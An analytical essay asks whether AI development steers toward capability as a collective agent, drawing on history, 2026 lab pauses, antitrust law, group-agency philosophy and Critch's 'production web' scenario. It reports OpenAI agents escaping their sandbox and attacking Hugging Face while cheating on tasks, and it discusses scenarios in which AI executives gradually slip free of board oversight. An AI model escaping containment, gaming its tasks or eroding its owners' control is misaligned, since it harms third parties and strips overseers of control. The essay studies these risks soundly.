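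Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the real test because nothing else can replace them, but the result is better than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties, inspections, promises to protect allies and the difficulty of making the materials all helped limit their spread. Advanced chips are also hard to make, so governments might limit the largest training runs in a similar way. But a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and private companies want AI far more than they wanted nuclear weapons.

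Early genetic engineering is closer to what Amodei and the employees are asking for. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers largely complied, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The biologists had far less money at stake than AI labs do, and they knew one another well. Still, their pause shows that researchers can slow down together without giving up their subject.

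Electricity in Britain may be the best economic comparison, because electricity was useful almost everywhere. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes explains that the British resisted large regional power systems for many years to protect local government. This slowed London's industrial development, while Chicago's output rose quickly. In 1926 Parliament created a body to build a national grid.

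When people refused a technology altogether, the advantage it offered was usually small or distant. When the advantage was large, people managed to slow the technology down, limit who had it or change how it worked. This gives considerable support to pacing AI, but little to the hope that every country will give up advanced AI for good.

### Telling momentum from a goal

Momentum carries a system in a straight line, so looking at how the system responds to an obstacle helps distinguish momentum from a goal. The same test distinguished Romeo from the iron filings.

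Hughes's theory makes this test harder to apply. He borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for a part of a technological system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. Edison's electric light needed a filament that didn't burn out quickly, so inventors worked on filaments until they had a durable one. Systems with a lot of momentum can therefore also be good at overcoming technical obstacles.

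AI development is now short of electricity and memory chips, and money is flowing toward both. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chip prices had risen with demand from data centres. Furman reports that construction for the power industry grew by 6 per cent in a year, while non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent. Ordinary prices can explain this, because a shortage makes memory chips and electricity more profitable to sell, whether or not suppliers care about AI.

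We would learn more from a bigger obstacle. Suppose a measure of capability has been rising by ten points a month, six from additional chips and four from better methods, and then nobody can buy more chips for two years. If momentum alone were at work, capability would keep rising by four points a month. If labs moved enough money and staff into research on methods to get back to ten, they would have found a way around the shortage. What they did next would depend on what had been holding the course.

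| What holds the course | What happens when labs can't buy more chips |
|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Labs finish current projects and use the chips they have until these wear out |
| Path dependence | Researchers keep refining the same kind of model, even if another kind would need fewer chips |
| Belief that rivals will carry on | Labs slow down once they see that their rivals have no more chips either |
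| Each lab's pursuit of profit | Labs look for better methods as long as customers will pay for better models |
| A collective goal of capability | Labs look for better methods even when customers won't pay for better models |

A profit motive and a collective goal predict the same behaviour until customers stop paying for improvement. Around 1970, customers stopped paying for more speed in aircraft, and manufacturers worked on making seats cheaper instead of looking for another way to fly faster.

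## What happened when people tried to slow the field

A lab that stops training for six weeks creates the kind of disturbance needed for the compensation and substitution checks. If nearly everyone in the field wants faster progress, few people will try to slow down, and their colleagues will ignore those who do. If the field is drifting, the lab will end up six weeks behind where it would have been, and its rivals will continue at their planned pace. If the field steers toward capability, rivals will work faster to make up the lost progress, and investors, customers or officials will push the lab to speed up again.

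The best available model's score is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In an invented example, two labs each release a model every six months, staggered so that a new one appears every three months and scores 30 points higher than the last. One lab then starts releasing its models six weeks late. During each delay, the best available model scores 30 points lower than it would have. Then the late model comes out, and the rival's next one follows on its usual date, with the same score it would have had anyway. The field appears to have made up for the delay, although the rival did nothing differently.

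Averaged over the year, this delay sets the field back 7.5 points. If both labs were six weeks late, the setback would be 15 points. Half of the slowdown disappears simply because there are two labs, so evidence of steering has to show that a rival released a model earlier, or released a better one, than it would have anyway.

### Two attempts in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major lab announced a pause, and Musk launched his own lab that July.

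Because nobody paused, we can't tell from the letter whether the field would have compensated for a pause. The letter also isn't good evidence that competition prevented one, since some people who worried about the same risks thought a pause was premature. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

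The crisis at OpenAI that November looks more like a corrective response. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

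However, Altman's dismissal was probably not an attempt to slow AI down. A law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not led the board to fire him. The staff also had ordinary reasons to want him back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman's firing from OpenAI gives mixed support to the idea that people in the field are replaceable. If chief executives were interchangeable, the staff could have carried on under the interim one, but they insisted on Altman. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff is better evidence of substitution, because many of the same people would soon have been building the same kind of model for another company if they had accepted.

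### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs have written into their safety policies the expectation that if they hold back, a competitor will go ahead. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small if a rival had already gone ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors were not stopping.

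A lab can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab with both kinds of clause would follow its rivals whether they sped up or slowed down. If every lab had both, and labs could check on one another, going slow together could be about as stable as going fast together. That is hard to reconcile with a field that moves toward capability whatever happens, but easy to explain if labs mainly fear being the only one to slow down.

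### Forced stops and accidents

The US government slowed the field in mid-2026, after open letters had failed to. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

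OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.6, nearly ready when Anthropic's disappeared from the market. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have trained it in response, and the two labs were just taking turns releasing models. The officials' decision is more informative because they held back OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's, which no lab could have done by slowing itself down.

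OpenAI also voluntarily paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. OpenAI improved its security afterwards, but agents escaped again in September and it paused training a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

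These pauses show that a leading lab can stop without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it will do so for the public's sake, since a lab that has just lost control of its models also has selfish reasons to stop. Another escape could drive away customers and bring in regulators. OpenAI later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not estimate it in the post described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

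### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

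Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how to control the models.

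Musk, Altman and Hassabis all agreed with the essay within nine hours, so these rivals had probably wanted the same thing for a while. That fits a coordination game, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. But agreeing with an essay is easy, and their replies did not commit their companies to any particular limit.

Resistance came quickly too. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reports that AI stocks fell that week and calls the market's reaction a strong incentive against slowing down. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns. Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the assumption that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible.

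The steering reading predicts pressure against restraint, but here that pressure has simpler explanations. Shareholders sell when they expect lower profits, whether or not the field has a goal. The politics of AI that month also pushed both for and against restraint, whereas a system correcting toward a goal would push in one direction. On the side of restraint, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

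### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between labs to delay better models could easily look like an agreement to restrict output. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

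The Lawfare article argues that the antitrust problem is most serious for a coordinated pause, and that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from working together on safety. In 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies have less guidance than before. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, even without a new law.

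Antitrust law is the closest thing the field has to a thermostat. If labs agree to slow down, officials or customers can take them to court, and the court can order them to compete again. This is true negative feedback, but it restores competition rather than capability, and competition is a goal that Congress chose deliberately in 1890. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a single lab from slowing down on its own or Congress from slowing all the labs.

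### Washington and Beijing

Amodei asked for such a law in his second essay, on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the proposal's five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A legal limit would avoid the antitrust problem because the labs would not need an agreement, and no lab would have to fear that its rivals were breaking one.

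The White House had shifted its position somewhat by then. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence supported industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators don't slow development, but they would make a lab's promise to slow down easier to believe because outsiders could watch the lab.

China is harder to include in a slowdown. When American labs called for a slower pace, Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. The White House has since taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government find out whether an accident abroad was dangerous, but it would not limit training.

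Amodei thinks American labs can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese labs are eight months behind and continue at the same speed, American labs could slow down by up to eight months. But if Chinese labs rely partly on copying American methods, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. Chinese labs might instead speed up because they see a chance to overtake, which would be real compensation for the American slowdown. Nobody can yet tell which of these would happen, because American labs have not slowed down for long enough.

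### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

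Along with delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs "are rarely more than a few months apart".

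This counts against a strong version of the steering claim, in which competition or investors would have stopped a leading lab from slowing down. Anthropic had just sold shares to people who expected enormous growth, and it slowed down anyway. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, at $98.85, compared with $83 at the listing. Many things move a share price, so one morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors were punishing the company, as some had seemed to punish the industry in September.

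Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days, or 360 to 540 days with waits of 60 to 90 days.

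The real gain from 14 days is probably smaller still. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it. If so, researchers who gave up all AI for 14 days would still do about half their usual work, so they would lose about a week. In practice they would lose less, because they could keep using the previous model.

The two figures also show roughly how much competition holds Anthropic back. Its chief executive thinks 60 to 90 days would be right if everyone had to wait, but Anthropic is waiting only 14 days on its own. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he would like for the whole industry, whereas a lab in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not wait at all.

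Häggström thinks labs should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He supports SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), a proposal that Scott Alexander opposed in November and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended. The case for stopping depends heavily on the substitution check. If rivals fully replaced a lab that stopped, the lab would give up its influence and delay nothing, so the only reason to stop would be to raise awareness. If rivals only carried on as before, as in the example of two labs taking turns, stopping would also delay the field somewhat. A lab that stops entirely has more effect than one that releases its models six weeks late, but it also leaves more customers and staff for rivals to absorb.

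### A limit and the ways around it

Altman and Brockman published their call for limits on AI on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Under their proposal, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as a common measure, as Pachocki had a week earlier. In Pachocki's version, each lab could adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

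Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details, it is hard to say whether the proposal would slow anyone down. A limit well above today's models would let labs race toward it, and might even give them a common target.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that a limit based on loss alone would have serious drawbacks. Loss measures only pretraining, so labs could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which raises safety problems of its own. They could also spend the time finding better ways to train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much capability a loss limit could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference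 came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan in effect predicted that if a limit stopped labs from lowering their loss, they would make their models more capable by another route. Working around an obstacle in this way can suggest a goal, but it would not show that the field has one of its own. Each lab wants better models, so each would look for whatever methods the limit left open. Whether or not the field has a goal, the practical conclusion for a regulator is to limit several measures at once, or to limit something that every method needs, such as computing power.

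### Did progress slow down?

While leaders were calling for restraint, OpenAI's models were improving faster than ever on Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss. By Cotra and Denain's figures, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In terms of perplexity, the improvement went from about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent.

The field's acceleration began about five months before the employees published their letter and six months before OpenAI's first pause, so it can't have been a reaction to either. The two fitted lines can't show whether the pauses had any effect, because a single straight line is fitted to all the models since February. But progress at OpenAI has been fast enough that short pauses have had no obvious effect on the figures.

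*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't involve AI speeding up its own development. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then combined two years of research in a single model, known as Spud, finished around March 2026. The steep line would then show a lab catching up after a long stall. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks it is the simplest explanation and that other theories should have to improve on it.

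If gw is right, a pause might delay AI by less than its full length. During the stall, OpenAI kept collecting chips and ideas that it could not yet use in pretraining. Once it had solved its problems, it could use them together and improve very quickly. People who study AI policy call such a stockpile an overhang. A lab that paused voluntarily could build up an overhang in the same way, then make up much of the lost progress without any help from rivals. That would pass the compensation check, though only a single lab would be compensating.

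In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models had sped up. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which let them catch up and take the lead. The two accelerations together did not make the frontier advance four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

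This pattern partly fits substitution, since the lead passed from one lab to another and progress continued. But neither lab had withdrawn, and two companies that learned the same technique a year apart would produce the same chart without either responding to the other.

The measures also differ for 2026, when OpenAI's loss figures show a break that doesn't appear in the Epoch index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without scoring much higher on tests where its rivals are allowed to write long answers. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore weaker evidence about general capability than it first appears.

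Continued acceleration is weak evidence for a collective goal, because progress sped up while many of the people responsible for it wanted a slower pace. But positive feedback or a lab's recovery from a stall could produce the same result. Anthropic's delay is clearer evidence against one, because a strong pull toward capability should have prevented the delay or at least made it damaging to the company, and so far there is little sign of either.

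### Whose interests did the calls serve?

All of this assumes that the labs meant what they said. After Amodei's first essay, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that failing to do so would confirm his charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, had already made a similar complaint about Amodei's earlier warnings, arguing that calls for more regulation from someone with so much money at stake in AI deserve some scepticism. Berkowitz suggested another motive: the companies may have seen public restraint as their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

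Sacks's dare is a reasonable test, and Anthropic has partly passed it by delaying a training run without asking its rivals to do the same. But the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, and the chips intended for pretraining could have been used for other work. Fixing 18,000 security issues would also be worth doing for commercial reasons alone. Large projects often run late, so outsiders can't easily check whether the model would have been ready to train in November.

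A selfish company and a sincere one would also ask for many of the same things. Both would prefer rules that bind their competitors, and both would do less alone than they recommend for everyone. They would be easier to tell apart if a delay became expensive. If a rival released a clearly better model and customers began to leave, but Anthropic still held back because its safety work was unfinished, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

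Amodei also admits a problem with Anthropic's strategy. The company can raise industry standards more effectively if it is ahead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Even a sincere lab that follows this strategy will push the frontier forward most of the time, so observers who look only at its models may not be able to tell it apart from a lab with no other goal.

### Votes against data centres

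Some of the firmest opposition in 2026 came from people outside the industry. Berkowitz noted that data centres were already unpopular by September, and in November voters in some American communities backed local measures to restrict them. Opponents commonly worry about electricity bills, water use and pollution.

The voters who rejected data centres were mostly protecting their towns, but their votes could still slow AI down. The votes are also a cleaner test of whether the field can be slowed than the labs' own pauses, because the companies did not choose them. If a company builds the same data centre in the next county, the votes will have moved the industry without slowing it. If refusals spread until suitable sites become scarce, computing capacity will grow more slowly whatever the labs want. It is too early to tell which will happen, because large sites take years to plan and build.

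### What to measure in 2027

Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December, so nobody could yet say whether rivals had filled the gap. Several measurements over the following year would help answer that, and observers should write down a forecast for each one before the results come in.

| What to measure | If nothing compensates | If the field compensates |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' training and release dates | They keep to the schedules they had before Anthropic's delay | They bring training runs or releases forward |
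| Anthropic's loss and test scores | They stay about six weeks behind the earlier trend | They return to the earlier trend |
| Anthropic's customers and technical staff | Most of them stay | Many move to rivals, which expand to take them in |
| The 14-day waiting period | Anthropic keeps or lengthens it | Anthropic shortens or drops it after losing ground |
| Capability under a limit on loss, if labs adopt one | It slows along with loss | It keeps rising at its old speed by other methods |
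| Computing capacity after local refusals | It falls short of earlier plans | Companies build as much elsewhere |

Some of these signs would be ambiguous. Anthropic might catch up on its own because it had built up an overhang, or drop the waiting period because a better safeguard had replaced it. The most convincing result would be several changes in the same direction, with evidence that the delay caused them.

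A six-week delay may also be too short to detect from models' scores. At OpenAI's recent rate, six weeks of progress lowers the loss by only about 0.018, and the 13 models in its published figures came out roughly four months apart on average, so a six-week delay can easily fall between two releases. The effect would be much easier to see if Anthropic extended the delay to six months or if several labs slowed down together.

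The labs' internal schedules would be better evidence than their scores. If a rival moved a training run from February to December because Anthropic had postponed its own, managers would probably have discussed the reason in writing. Evaluators with employee-like access could look for such decisions and check whether Anthropic's 100 employees were still working on safety in the spring or had gone back to making models more capable.

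## Whether the field is an agent, and who answers for what it does

If rivals make up for Anthropic's delay, that will be some evidence that the field steers toward capability, but it won't show that the field is an agent. A group agent, such as a housing co-operative, forms its own judgements and aims through a joint procedure and acts on them.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the standard account of group agency in *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they hold that an agent needs beliefs about how things are, desires about how things should be, and a capacity to act on them. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions, and a frontier lab plainly can too. Anthropic's delay involved all three, since its managers judged that the next model needed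 more safety work, wanted that work done and moved staff to it.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that such descriptions are more than metaphors. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational decision-makers. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing beliefs and aims to it, List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe it has them. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain where they walk. Even striking workers who share an intention needn't be a group agent, because each still decides individually.

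A group can be an agent even when its members disagree, so the quarrels within AI development don't rule out the field being one. It is harder to say what the field believes. Share prices come closest to a collective belief, since each combines many investors' forecasts into one number, but no lab has to act on them.

### Three labs take a vote

Adding up the members' opinions wouldn't give the field a view of its own. List and Pettit show why with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three labs vote on whether to keep training at full speed. They agree to proceed if and only if two claims are true: that rivals will continue if one lab pauses, and that a pause would then be useless.

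| | Rivals will continue | A pause is then useless | So we proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab B | Yes | No | No |
| Lab C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each lab's answers are consistent. Lab B thinks a pause would do some good even if rivals carried on, and Lab C expects rivals to pause too. But the majority answers form a combination that no lab holds. Most labs agree that a pause would do no good if rivals carried on, and most agree that rivals would carry on, yet most reject the conclusion that follows from those two claims.

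The labs would proceed if they voted only on the two claims and accepted whatever followed, but not if they voted only on the conclusion. The same opinions give opposite results, so the group has no view until it chooses a procedure.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this difficulty is general. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions from members, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

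Firms get around this by giving up one of those requirements. They give a chief executive's opinion more weight than an engineer's, or a board settles the reasons first and derives the decision from them. The staff usually then carry out the decision. But a procedure makes a group an agent only as long as its members accept the results, and sometimes they don't. OpenAI's board, for example, could not make its dismissal of Altman last.

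Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that the formal conditions behind List and Pettit's argument naturally describe how groups reach judgements. Real groups usually talk before they vote, and Lab A might persuade Lab B that a pause is useless. This criticism seems fair, but it gives little reason to think the AI field is an agent. Labs can talk to one another, but they have no meeting whose conclusions bind them. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can publish joint advice but can't order a member to postpone a training run.

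### What a binding pact would change

A pact could make the three labs a group agent if it gave them a voting rule, inspectors and penalties. It would also change the facts they were voting on, because if all three had to stop together, the claim that rivals will continue would be false. Labs A and B would then join Lab C in rejecting that claim. All three would vote against proceeding, without having to change their views on whether a lone pause is useful.

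A fourth lab outside the pact could reverse this result. If it were certain to carry on, all three members would accept that rivals will continue. Lab A and Lab C think a pause is useless if rivals continue, so they would outvote Lab B and the group would proceed.

Members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, agree on production targets and then often exceed them. OPEC can form judgements and aims, but its ability to act on them depends on members keeping their word. An AI pact would have the same weakness unless inspectors could detect large training runs. Investors and chip suppliers would also remain outside the pact, so only part of the field would become an agent.

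### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

A group can keep to a course without a formal procedure. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also "agent-agnostic", because different people can take the lead. Critch points out that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

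Critch's main example is an imagined future called the production web. Companies adopt AI software that recommends more profitable decisions, and those that don't automate fall behind. The software replaces managers before engineers in one version and engineers before managers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends with automated companies trading among themselves and using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

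Critch sees competitive pressure as the control loop behind all three versions, because it favours faster production and eliminates slower methods, including human work. A forecaster could therefore predict automation without knowing whose job would be lost first. Critch recommends reducing this pressure as well as giving AI systems better aims. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and supports a proposal for firms to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

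It is less clear that this control loop keeps the field at any particular speed. A racing cyclist who drops behind the bunch loses its shelter and works hard to rejoin it, but the bunch as a whole can ride quickly or slowly. Similarly, a lab loses out by being slower than its rivals, but if every lab slowed down equally, none would fall behind. Labs might still speed up again, but because each could gain by getting ahead, as in the two-lab race, rather than because of the loop. The loop is therefore a better reason to doubt that one lab can slow the field alone than to doubt that all of them could do it together.

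Critch advises against treating these processes as agents because it would "introduce more confusion than it's worth". For readers who want to do so anyway, he suggests an informal definition in which an agent is a process that runs across several other agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A traffic jam would arguably qualify, since it can last for hours while every car in it leaves and others arrive. Treating a traffic jam as an agent, for example by trying to negotiate with it, would be pointless, which is a good reason to take Critch's advice.

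### Would obedient AI systems behave this way?

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company in the production web would pursue production for its own sake if its AI systems did what its shareholders wanted. Shareholders need oxygen, so if it were running out, an obedient system would presumably put as much effort into securing it as into building factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned.

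Critch replied that owners could lose control in small steps. At first, an automated chief executive consults the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without consulting it, even though the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Critch called this a failure to bargain, and argued that additional researchers would do more good by working on cooperation between companies than on making each company's AI more obedient.

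Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content while moving further from what they really want. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives, if they were mostly well behaved, wouldn't make a deal with each other.

Christiano also thought that Critch overestimated how quickly competition would eliminate owners who cared about people. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 per cent of their income and one owner saved 95 per cent, spending the rest on human welfare, that owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall would be only about 31 per cent, which strengthens his case that such owners would lose ground slowly. The careful lab in the earlier example of selection lost ground much faster because caution slowed its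 growth far more. Critch and Christiano therefore disagree partly about how much growth a company gives up by respecting human interests, which researchers could try to estimate.

The AI researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and that obedient AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3 per cent.

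Christiano's objection is strong against the ending of Critch's story, because people whose AI systems obeyed them would be unlikely to let those systems use up the oxygen. The objection is weaker against the claim that competition makes labs go faster than they would like. Perfect obedience to shareholders would not have helped either lab in the two-lab race, because each was already doing the best it could for itself.

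### What the collective description adds

Almost everything that the collective description predicts about AI labs also follows from the labs' own aims and incentives. For example, if a lab withdraws a popular model, knowing that its rivals want revenue is enough to predict that they will go after its customers.

Describing the field as a whole is most useful when its members change. In 2021 nobody could have named xAI or DeepSeek as future competitors, since neither existed until 2023, but one could have predicted that newcomers would copy whatever had worked for the leading labs. We can describe the field this way without assuming that it believes or wants anything.

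List's test gives the same answer. A lab's decisions are hard to explain without mentioning its plans, whereas "competition between labs" explains everything that "the field wants capability" does, and more clearly. On present evidence, the field is not an agent, though some of its members are agents and a pact among them could create another.

### Did a few founders choose the goal?

In a rival account that involves no collective goal, a few founders and investors decided to build human-level AI, and everyone else had to respond.

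There is good evidence that the founders chose the direction. DeepMind's founders set out to build general-purpose AI in 2010, when few researchers took the idea seriously and there was little money in it. OpenAI's founders adopted a similar aim in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Competition between frontier labs can't explain DeepMind's decision, because there was hardly any competition in 2010. The founders' vision, which Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise, explains it much better.

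Wealthy companies then funded the founders' work. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to release a rival chatbot. OpenAI's decision had changed what was sensible for other labs, much as the first snowmobiles did for the Sámi herders.

But even the founders sometimes explained their choice by what others would do. In a 2015 email to Musk, later made public in their legal dispute, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was still making a choice, but he believed AI would be developed even if he refused to take part.

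If the founders imposed the goal, the field should change course when they change their minds. Musk helped found OpenAI, but when he supported a pause in 2023, none followed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and Google kept building larger models. The lab heads who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 had achieved only short delays by December. Three months isn't long, but people who could set the pace on their own should have been able to change it faster.

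The account therefore seems largely right about direction but much weaker on speed. It also can't show that AI would have developed differently without these founders. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation, and others might have used it to pursue general-purpose AI a few years later. But a delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal, so "nobody chose it" understates the responsibility of the people who did choose.

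### Many hands

A researcher discovers a training method, a manager approves its use, investors pay for the chips, and an official decides not to regulate. If the resulting model causes harm, each can blame the others. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People usually blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility, and prefers to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

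The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. AI development often looks more like fragmented responsibility. A manager may be responsible for cutting a safety test short and an official for not requiring one, even if neither is responsible for the speed of the race.

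List argues that members answer for a group agent's actions only if they carried them out, authorised them as a director, shareholder or regulator, or designed the organisation as a founder or policymaker. Under this scheme, the founders of AI labs don't escape responsibility just because someone else runs the company now.

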